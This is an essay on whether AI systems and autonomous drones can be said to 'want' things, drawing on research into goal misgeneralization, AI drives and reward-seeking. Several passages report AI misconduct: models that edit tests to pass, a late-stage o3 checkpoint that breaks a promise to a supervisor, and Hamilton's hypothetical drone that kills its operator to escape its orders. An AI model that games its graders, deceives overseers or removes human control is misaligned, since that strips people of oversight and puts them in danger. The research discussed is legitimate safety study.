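Swift steered towards roughly what its reward function favoured. A few years earlier, experiments with video games had shown that a policy can score very well in training and still steer towards something else. The best-known of these, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

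Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When the coin moved, it still dodged the enemies. The researchers distinguish the *intended objective*, here the coin, from the *behavioural objective*, which is what the agent appears to optimize. Their formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, so that a policy that is merely incompetent doesn't count as having the wrong goal.

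An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be a misleading measure of whether it is seeking them. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

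It is also hard to say exactly what goal the agent had. Its behaviour fits both running to the right and running to the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the system that chose the actions and the part that evaluated them had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be too simple to speak of "the system's goal".

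Other games gave similar results. An agent trained on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so it had mainly learned the colour. The drone that may have learned to chase green things poses the same problem.

More varied training helps. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent became much better at going for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that placing coins throughout the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level. But engineers can only vary the features they think of. If they suspect that colour matters, they will put red trucks into the drone's simulator, but the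 drone may still be misled by the trucks' shadows or the roads they drive on.

### What "purpose-built" leaves open

A thermostat's designer writes the rule it follows, but the designers of a trained system write only the rule for scoring its behavior. If two policies earn the same score on every training case, the scores can't determine which one the system learns. For example, "get the coin" and "go right" both earned 10 points on every training level, so some other factor must have determined which one the program learned.

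Langosco and colleagues expect a system to end up with whichever goal is easier to learn. A substitute goal may be easier because it depends on simpler features than the intended one, as a direction is simpler than a coin, or because the system achieves it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

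Someone built the trained drone to destroy trucks. That explains why it exists and is fairly good evidence of what it will do in conditions like those of its training, but much weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere. With the language-directed drone, even the intended purpose differs among the people involved. The company that trained the model probably wanted a general assistant, the engineers who put it on a drone wanted a weapon, and the officer wanted one truck destroyed.

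The trained drone's assigned purpose is still to destroy trucks, so it malfunctions when it chases green things. But unlike a drone with a jammed rudder, it steers around obstacles to reach the wrong object. To predict that it will chase a green tractor, we need to know what it tracks, and we can't learn that from its assigned purpose.

"Go right" is a simpler goal than "get the coin", and it predicts what the agent does in levels nobody has tried yet. The objection to the blue-minimizing robot, that one can always invent a more convoluted goal to fit each new failure, therefore has less force here.

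### Colonel Hamilton's story

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations in the US Air Force, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. Sometimes the operator told it not to attack, which prevented it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it attacked the tower that transmitted the operator's orders.

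The Air Force denied conducting any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run, although he still considered the outcome plausible.

So the story isn't evidence of how any real drone behaved. It is more useful as a thought experiment, because it works only if the drone's policy represents, or at least responds to, quite a lot. Hamilton said that the system "started realising" that the operator was in its way. The homing drone couldn't realise this, because it responds only to a signal and not to the operator.

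The trained drone gets no points in flight, so it couldn't attack the operator to earn them. It might attack because similar attacks had raised its score in training. To learn this, it would need a simulation that included an operator it could harm, and in which harming the operator stopped the orders not to attack targets. The drone would also have to try this at least once, perhaps by accident, before training could reinforce it. If the operator existed in the simulation only as an occasional "no" message, the drone couldn't learn to attack the operator.

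The planning drone could do it without practice, but only if its model of the world represented that the orders come from a person, that the drone's actions can reach this person, and that acting on them would stop the orders. If the model treated the orders as something that just happens, the drone's search would never find a plan that involved the operator.

The story also depends on two assumptions about the rules of the mission. The first is that silence counts as permission, since a drone that needs a "yes" before each attack gains nothing by losing the person who can give it. The second is that an attack still earns points when the operator has forbidden it. Suppose there are ten targets worth one point each and the operator forbids four. A drone that obeys gets 6 points and a drone that escapes the operator's control gets 10. A penalty for harming the operator therefore has to exceed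 the 4-point difference, so 3 is too small and 5 is enough. But the drone can avoid that penalty and still get 10 points by silencing the operator in another way, as it does in the story by attacking the tower. If forbidden attacks earned nothing, the drone would have no reason to harm or silence the operator.

None of this requires the drone to resent the operator or care about points. A planning drone whose stored goal was "as many sites destroyed as possible" would find the same plan even if it had never received a point.

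### Drives, motivations and wants

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, often use psychological words for such cases, but they don't all mean the same thing by them.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Psychologists usually use the word differently, for an inner state such as hunger that pushes an animal to act. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. It needs no separate urge to survive, which is also Russell's point about self-preservation, so the planning drone could have this drive but the homing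 drone can't.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom used "motivation" to mean an agent's final goals and "intelligence" to mean, roughly, its skill at finding means to its ends. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom noted that the Humean theory of motivation supports the thesis, but he didn't think the thesis depends on it. In *Superintelligence* he distinguished "motivation selection", which shapes what a machine tries to do, from "capability control", which limits what it can do.

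The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word in much the same way in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), which asks how developers could control an AI's motivations well enough that it would reject a chance to go rogue even if going rogue would succeed. They can't safely test this by giving the AI a real chance, so they have to infer it from how the AI behaves when it has none. The problem is the same as in CoinRun, except that developers can't move the coin to see what happens. Carlsmith proposes studying how AI systems generalize across harmless cases until developers can predict what the systems will do in dangerous ones. This also requires that the AI isn't faking good behaviour in the harmless cases.

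*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean certain high-level features inside a language model, which lie between its input and the features that select the next piece of text. The paper says explicitly that it isn't suggesting models feel desires as people do.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2023 that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". He reasons that the world is full of surprises, so a fixed plan for a long task will fail somewhere along the way. To succeed, a system must notice each obstacle and find a way round it. Soares calls this persistent return to a target "wanting", whatever goes on inside the system. This is very nearly what the cyberneticists meant by purposeful behaviour, although he has in mind systems much more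 capable than a torpedo.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in the explanations they published online with it. They again leave feelings aside. A chess program defends its queen as if it wanted to keep her, and it will still beat a player who denies that it wants anything. In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o1 was given a test in which it had to retrieve a hidden text from a server that had failed to start because of a mistake by the testers. The model found a way to start the server and make it return the text. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards such persistence on many tasks, and so produces systems that behave as if they want to succeed. They also argue that such systems will end up wanting something other than what their makers trained them for.

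### From competence to wants

Even if a capable system wants things in this sense, it may not have stable wants, ones that remain the same from one situation to the next. Swift gives us good reason to doubt that it does. It flew better than champions, but it couldn't continue after a crash because nobody had trained it to, whereas human pilots fly on if their drone still works. Its skill was limited to racing on one track. Soares could reply, correctly, that a race isn't a long task full of surprises. But then competence alone doesn't show that a system has stable wants, and we also need to know what kind of competence it has.

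Language models raise a different doubt. A drone directed by one may find its way around every obstacle to destroy a truck if told to, and may be just as persistent if told to escort the truck. Its persistence then depends on the instruction as much as on the model, and the only thing that stays the same between the two missions may be a disposition to follow instructions. A defender of Soares's view can say that this disposition is itself a want. That may be true, but it is very different from a lasting wish to destroy trucks, and the danger it poses depends mostly on who writes the instructions.

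A competent model may also have learned many separate habits. It can earn high rewards without ever representing reward. For example, it might learn to raise its score by marking difficult software tests as "skip", and do so by rote. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it wanted to pass the tests by any means and expect it to cheat in other ways, which it might never do.

Even if a system has one stable want, its competence doesn't tell us which. The CoinRun agent's competence was consistent with wanting either the coin or the end of the level. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since this uncertainty is a large part of what worries them. These objections are stronger against specialised machines like the trained drone than against general agents that have to cope with tasks nobody prepared them for. Rote habits are of little use on such tasks, so a system that succeeds at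 them probably has some more general way of steering, though we would need experiments to find out what it steers towards.

### Do models learn to want reward?

Reward itself is an obvious candidate for a goal that a system would keep across tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and a system that pursues it can do well in training without roundabout reasoning. It also argues that the same assumptions make several closely related goals plausible.

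The hypothesis is hard to test because a model that seeks reward and a model that pursues what its developers intended will do the same thing whenever the developers reward what they intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its work, and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers separated the two kinds of model by changing those beliefs.

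They could have just told the model what the grader likes, but it might not have believed them or might have recognised a test. So they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about a fictional world. In this world the grader rewards, say, double quotation marks in computer code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their measure is

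gap = rate(grader prefers double, leadership single) − rate(grader prefers single, leadership double),

where "rate" is how often the code uses double quotation marks. If the model follows the grader, the gap is positive, and if it follows the leadership, it is negative.

The second authority is there because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate that behavior.

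Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

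They then tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
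|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late stage, the model's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times higher under one belief than under the other, compared with about twice as high at the early stage. Without any of these documents, the late model also broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time. So it already lied without learning from the documents that the grader would approve, and it mostly stopped once it believed that the grader preferred honesty.

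A second experiment used models that Redwood Research had trained with a reward for passing tests, and which had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Nothing in the documents was about editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

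When Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed would earn approval, the model changed what it did. This is better evidence of a want than competence is, and it fits well with Smith's action-based theory of desire, which predicts that a desire for approval would show itself this way. The result doesn't show whether approval feels good to the model, or whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues also think a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others, so the tendency may be less stable than the word "want" suggests.

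The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The blogger vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and reported on 4 December 2026 that the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean the documents hadn't worked well. It could also mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, so for now I would not assume that reinforcement learning always does.

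*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a system earns 10,000 rewards in a single game, all of them can reinforce a habit like running to the right. If it earns them across 1,000 different games, a habit that works in only one game is reinforced about 10 times, but a strategy of working out what scores points and doing that could be reinforced 10,000 times. So the diversity that stopped the CoinRun agent from running past the coin might encourage a more capable system to pursue the score.

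Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on 3 December 2026, puts such arguments in measurable form. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This prediction is about what training selects for, so measurements like those on o3 are still needed to show what a particular model has learned.

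The trained drone can't be a reward-seeker in this sense, even though rewards shaped everything it does, because its network has no beliefs about a grader to change. The language-directed drone could be one, if its model came out of training like the late o3. It would then destroy the truck because it took the officer's instruction as a sign of what would earn approval. An engineer could still retype the instruction in seconds, but that would change only the model's beliefs about what earns approval. It is unclear what the instruction would make the model do if the model concluded that nobody was grading the mission.

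## Psychological words applied to machines and weapons

Researchers who write about "drives" or "reward-seeking" usually explain what they mean, but their readers may remember only the words. Suppose an engineer tells the officer who will launch the planning drone that it "wants to reach its target". The engineer may mean that the drone has a goal stored in its memory, while the officer imagines something like a determined soldier. Both could accept the sentence yet expect different behavior from the drone.

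### Four readings of one sentence

On the *literal* reading, "wants" means the same as in "the officer wants his dinner". The sentence is true if the drone has a desire, which depends on what desires are. The planning drone probably has one on Smith's theory, but nothing suggests that it does on the pleasure-based theory. A listener who thinks the sentence is true may wrongly infer that the drone has other traits that accompany wanting in people, such as disappointment at missing the truck or a willingness to listen to reason.

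A speaker can also use "want" as a *metaphor*, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start. The word keeps its ordinary meaning, but the speaker isn't claiming that the car has desires. The comparison is apt if, in the ways that matter to the conversation, the drone resembles someone who wants to get somewhere. A listener may carry the comparison too far. For example, a driver who hears that a homing drone "wants" to reach him may wrongly expect it to wait for him at the other end of a tunnel.

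On the *technical* reading, engineers have given a word such as "wants" a new meaning for machines. "The drone wants *X*" could mean that its program ranks actions by how close their predicted results come to *X*. Anyone who can read the program can check whether this is true. But a listener may still take the word in its ordinary sense and think that the engineers have found a desire in the drone.

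The sentence may also be *mistaken*, if the speaker means it literally and the drone has no desires. Someone who notices this may then wrongly conclude that the drone won't keep pursuing the truck.

Some writers would call "The drone wants the truck" nonsense rather than false. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this complaint about scientists who write that the brain thinks or sees. *Does the Brain Think?* (2022) offers a kinder reading, in which "the brain" stands for the whole person, just as "hands" stands for sailors in "all hands on deck". "The drone wants the truck" could similarly mean that the officer wants the truck. The sentence would then become false if he heard of a ceasefire and changed his mind, even if the drone were still flying towards the truck.

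### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as "GOAL" that programmers give to parts of a program after the abilities they hope the parts have. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his remark that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title as McDermott's paper, notes that McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

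The planning drone does fairly well on this test. If the engineer renames its stored goal "G0034", he can still show that the program compares every predicted result with G0034 and that editing G0034 changes the flight. This is good evidence that the stored goal directs the drone's behaviour, but not that it is a desire. Names of weapons can also be misleading. "Loyal Wingman" refers to combat drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, but a drone that obeys whoever controls its software isn't loyal in the way a comrade is.

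Restating a psychological word in technical terms can also show that it was informative. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* criticises David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, for saying that AlphaGo didn't think it would win until near the end of a game. But the program estimates its chance of winning, so Silver's remark translates easily into a claim about that estimate. Demis Hassabis's statement that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players" is more ambiguous, because it could describe the program or its developer's ambitions.

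Robin Hill says that AlphaGo does not "want" to win. She thinks our poor vocabulary forces us to describe machines in human terms, and that what sounds like a machine's will only manifests an earlier will. She points out that nobody worries about a printer's ambitions when it prints one blank page after another. But unlike a printer, which doesn't look for more paper when its tray is empty, the planning drone looks for another route when one is closed. People who use the word "want" for the drone and not for the printer are responding to a real difference, though it doesn't show that the drone has a will.

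### Borrowed words

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) accept some psychological words for machines. Hardly anyone confuses a computer's memory with a person's, and "learning" is broad enough to cover both machines and animals. But they worry about richer terms, such as agency, perception and motivation, for three reasons.

Psychologists have demanding standards for applying psychological terms. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to ascribe mental states to others. Researchers took forty years to approach a consensus, partly because an animal can pass many of the tests by following rules about behaviour. In 2018 AI researchers built a network that passed a classic theory-of-mind test, but Shevlin and Halina think psychologists would say that it was only reading behaviour.

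Another reason is that many rich terms are *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. For example, AI researchers have written about "intrinsically motivated agents". In the work that Shevlin and Halina cite, this meant roughly that one part of a program rewarded another for reaching subgoals in a video game. A policymaker could easily take the phrase to mean that the program had desires of its own, or even some moral responsibility.

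Their last and most speculative reason is that familiar words may hide what is new. Machine vision makes some errors that people don't and avoids some that they do, so a new word might describe it better than "perception". They also think machines could conceivably soon have some of these capacities literally, which would make it even harder for readers to tell which sense an author intends.

*Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) explains that AI researchers and brain scientists borrow words from each other. A new science needs words faster than it can invent them, and the words it borrows keep their old associations. In psychology, "attention" means giving priority to signals that matter for what an animal is doing, while in a language model it is a calculation that assigns weights to words. Brain scientists, in turn, describe neurons as "encoding"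 and "transmitting" information, terms taken from computing. These borrowings make machines and minds seem more alike, and each makes the other look natural. Bender (2024) cites a similar criticism by Baria and Cross, that the metaphor of the brain as a computer credits the computer with "more wisdom than is due".

Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform this language, but they hope that its meaning will change. Their example is horsepower. James Watt measured how much a mine horse could lift, and defined one horsepower as 550 foot-pounds per second to help sell steam engines. Engineers still use the unit, and nobody takes it to mean that an engine is like a horse. The example is encouraging, but Watt kept one measurable feature of horses, and people came to agree on it. There is no such agreement yet about which feature of wanting to keep for machines. The scores in bits that MacDermott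 and colleagues propose could be a candidate, but they depend on which goals the observer lists.

### The case for literal use

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks we should take many of these words literally. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she discusses scientists who write that plants choose, bacteria cooperate and neurons predict. She argues that "decide" refers to the same kind of thing in a fruit fly as in a person. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a summary of this view, she compares it to vision. People learned what seeing is from their own case, but we accept that a mantis shrimp really sees too, although its visual system is very different from ours.

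Figdor argues partly from a model that psychologists use to explain many human decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The same model fits the behaviour of fruit flies. Some people reply that "decide" must have a different, weaker meaning for flies. In *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor answers that they need a reason for drawing a line between humans and flies that doesn't assume human decisions are the standard.

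Figdor's critics attack different parts of this argument. The review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that she leaves out the possibility that an animal's capacity differs from ours without being a lesser version of it. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most of these uses of psychological words only extend senses the words already had, possibly behaviourist ones. This seems plausible for "want", since English speakers have long said that a plant wants watering without meaning that it has desires. In *Why I am not a literalist* (2020), Drayson argues that Figdor relies on controversial interpretations of scientific models, and that even the right interpretation wouldn't show that our psychological concepts are changing radically.

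The argument from shared models has a gap, because a word can be literally true of one system but not of another that fits the same model. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in certain electrical circuits. Both literally oscillate, but only the weight literally bounces. So a shared model justifies using a word literally only if the model captures what the word means, and theories of desire disagree about what "want" means.

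Figdor also separates taking a sentence literally from accepting it as true. She allows that all the claims about plants and bacteria could turn out to be false. She currently limits her view to living things only because the evidence so far is about them, and she expects that advances in AI may remove the limit. Her approach would be to take "the drone wants its target" literally and then investigate whether it is true.

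### Asking a machine to try harder

People often say things like "my phone thinks we're in the car park". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers this harmless because people don't mean it seriously and wouldn't, for example, ask their watch to get the time right next time. With language models, figurative and serious uses of such words are harder to tell apart, because telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers.

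Shanahan recommends that we keep reminding ourselves that the core model predicts likely continuations of text. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't the same as knowing a fact about a star. But the core model is only one component, and what we can say about the whole system depends on the other components.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that his question was how to use the word "belief", not what machines ultimately are. He was replying to readers who thought he meant that such systems can never have beliefs. The word applies most naturally to a creature that finds something out and then acts differently. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water. We need less caution in using the word as engineers add cameras, more kinds of action and finally a body. The language-directed drone has all of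 these, since it can fly over the hill, see that the truck has gone, and turn back. On Shanahan's account, we therefore need fewer caveats to speak of this drone's beliefs than of a chatbot's, even if the chatbot's model is far better.

Shanahan and two colleagues also suggested describing a language model's conversation as role-play, an idea that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes up. When the drone reports that it wanted to reach the truck, we can say that the model is playing a character who wanted to. We then can't infer from the report that the drone felt an urge. Describing it this way doesn't make the drone less dangerous, because the flight software carries out whatever the character decides.

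Some lawyers use "want" for machines, but they define the word. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. A court could then take resources away from the agents if they caused harm. One objection is that penalties work on people because people fear them, and machines have no fear. Arbel and colleagues answer that they use "want" only "in a purely behaviorist sense", meaning that the agents behave in complex ways that tend to bring about certain outcomes. Competent agents will therefore avoid anything that gets in the way of those outcomes.

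Arbel and colleagues' proposal is about AI agents in the economy, but the drones show that it requires more than their definition includes. No penalty would change the homing drone's course, however reliably it reaches the signal. To respond to a penalty, a system has to predict it and treat it as a setback to its goal. The planning drone could do this only if its model of the world included courts and fines. The proposal still needs no claim about feelings, because an experimenter could test whether an agent responds to penalties by observing its behavior.

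### Triangles, robots and chatbots

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moving around a rectangle that opened and closed, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as people fighting, chasing each other or hiding. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and nearly all of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. The shapes had no faces, so their movement alone must have suggested aggression. A drone that follows a truck through every turn gives an observer the same kind of cue.

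People are more cautious about explaining a robot's behaviour in mental terms when they are also offered a mechanical explanation. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 people 35 sequences of photographs of iCub, a robot that looks like a child. For each sequence, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation and a mental one. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), so they leaned towards the mechanical explanations, but not strongly.

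Fluent language may be a stronger cue than movement. *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of history only people produced open-ended, meaningful language, so it is natural to assume a mind behind the words. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults about ChatGPT, 67 per cent thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some subjective experience. People who used it more often tended to attribute more experience to it.

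These results don't show which reading the participants had in mind. A student who writes that the triangle is angry may just be telling the story in the easiest way. *Interpreting ordinary uses of psychological and moral terms in the AI domain* (2023) examines three ways people might talk about robots' minds without meaning it literally: using the words in a technical sense, following social habits without noticing, or expressing emotions. An experimenter could learn more by checking what else people expect, such as whether someone who says the drone wants the truck also thinks it would be disappointed if it missed.

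### Machine team-mates

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applies such findings to soldiers who work with AI systems. He uses a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people anthropomorphise more when human explanations come easily to mind, when they badly need to understand what something will do, and when they lack company. Combat can create all three conditions. A soldier may have to predict an opaque machine within seconds, far from home, in a team whose survival depends on sticking together. Developers sometimes encourage the tendency because people cooperate more readily with machines that seem human.

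Johnson thinks soldiers may mistake speed and accuracy for tactical judgement, and then stop checking what the machine does. They may also come to care more about a machine on their own side than about the people on the other side. The researcher Julie Carpenter found some evidence of attachment when she interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel. Some had named their robots and felt sad or angry when one was destroyed, but they said this didn't affect how they used the robots.

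Most of Johnson's evidence comes from civilian studies, and he acknowledges that the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to accidents or riskier behaviour is anecdotal. He recommends training and monitoring rather than a ban on human-like designs. For the four drones, the main danger comes before launch, because nobody works alongside them in flight. An officer who thinks of the drone as a capable subordinate may send it into an area where he would never send a homing missile.

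### Principle (i)

In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles, lettered (a) to (k), on lethal autonomous weapons. Principle (i) says that these technologies "should not be anthropomorphized" in "crafting potential policy measures". It is closely related to principle (b), on human responsibility.

The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, thinks that people usually break the principle against anthropomorphising weapons by accident. Its example in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) is talk of machines "struggling to comply with the law" because they can't evaluate proportionality. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. People have to make that judgement, so a machine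 can no more struggle with it than a rifle can. The wording matters because it suggests that the solution is a cleverer machine. If we say instead that an officer can't judge the likely harm without knowing where the drone will strike, we might choose a smaller search area or a shorter flight. Article 36 notes that some opponents of autonomous weapons make the same mistake, and calls the principle "probably a useful reminder".

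The American government, which disagrees with Article 36 about much else, also supports the principle. The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) say that anthropomorphism can lead people to misjudge what a machine can do. It can also obscure the fact that the laws of war bind states and people, not machines, so no weapon, "smart" or "dumb," can violate them.

The principle doesn't define anthropomorphism, and officials can hardly avoid every word that also applies to people. The states' own draft describes weapons that "identify, select, and engage" targets. These verbs are acceptable if read technically, with "select" meaning that the system's processing determines which object it attacks. Johnson quotes a 2013 report in which a European steering group on drones said that citizens would expect drones to show "ethical behavior comparable to the human one", a phrase that is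 harder to read technically.

### What neutral words can hide

People can also underestimate a machine. Suppose the trained drone chases a green tractor, and the only explanation in the incident report is "the image classifier produced a false positive". This may be true, but it sounds like a momentary error, and a reader might not realise that the drone will follow the tractor round corners and correct for the wind. "It was trying to reach the tractor" makes this clear. Similarly, if the planning drone leaves its expected route, "navigation deviation" suggests a fault, whereas an officer who reads "it is looking for another way to the truck" can see that closing a second road may not stop it.

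Goal words can mislead. If a drone had learned to chase anything green, "it was trying to destroy a truck" would be the wrong description and would leave the driver of a green tractor without a warning. The best descriptions name the outcome the drone keeps returning to, the disturbances it can overcome and whatever makes it stop. An engineer might write that a homing drone steers towards any source of a certain signal, corrects for swerves, and stops correcting when the signal disappears. This description is more informative than "it wants the truck" and is unlikely to be mistaken for a claim about feelings or duties.

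Such a description doesn't break principle (i), because correcting for swerves isn't a distinctively human trait. But it takes longer to say, and "it's after us!" is a good choice of words for a driver to shout. For the language-directed drone, a description without psychological words may also become unmanageable. If a report of a ceasefire makes the drone turn back, the shortest accurate account may be that it took the report to be true and dropped its plan. An engineer can use those words and still record which report the drone received, what text the model wrote, and who told it to attack.

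## Motive, intention and responsibility when a drone kills

Suppose the trained drone, which learned to chase green things, strikes a green tractor and kills the farmer driving it. A company developed the drone, a commander ordered attacks on supply trucks in the area, and an operator launched it. None of them had heard of the farmer. If his family ask why he died, they may be asking about a goal, an intention, a motive or a reason, and each question may have a different answer.

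### Four questions about one strike

A *goal*, in the behavioural sense, need not involve a mind. An *intention* is a settled commitment to do something that guides further planning. Once the commander has decided to destroy the trucks, he stops considering whether to do it and starts planning where and when. A *motive* is what leads someone to form an intention. Two operators may both intend to destroy a truck, one to protect his comrades and the other to earn a medal. To *act for a reason* is to act because of something one thinks counts in favour of the action, such as the fact that the trucks carry fuel.

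| | Drone | Operator | Commander | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching green things | A destroyed supply truck | An enemy without supplies | A drone that hits trucks |
| Intention | None that anyone can identify | To launch the drone over this area | To have the trucks there destroyed | To build and sell the drone |
| Motive | None apparent | Duty, or perhaps a medal | Winning the war | Profit, or helping the army |
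| Reason for striking the tractor | None, only a cause (its colour) | None | None | None |

So nobody intended to kill the farmer. A soldier who shot him after mistaking his vehicle for a supply truck would at least have intended to kill its driver. The trained drone may not have mistaken the vehicle for anything, since it steers towards green things and the vehicle was green.

The other drones come closer to having intentions. The planning drone chooses a route round the hill and works out its later turns to fit that route, roughly as a person's intention guides their later decisions. The language-directed drone can also write down why it is attacking, and that text may affect what it does next. If either drone had mistaken the tractor for a truck, we could say that it intended to destroy a truck, at least on an action-based theory of desire. Neither shows any sign of a motive behind the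 goal someone gave it.

### The surrendering column

The best-known argument about responsibility is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wants revenge for robots the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

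Sparrow thinks that an army can fight justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he argues, it treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead never learn who killed them and why. He then considers each candidate for that responsibility.

The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

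We hold commanders responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders don't determine what it does, and it would be unfair to punish him for a choice he didn't make.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that we would have to feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Mechanical trouble, such as friction in its gears, wouldn't satisfy a victim's family. If a machine could suffer in the right way, it would in effect be one of our soldiers, so sending it would no longer spare soldiers.

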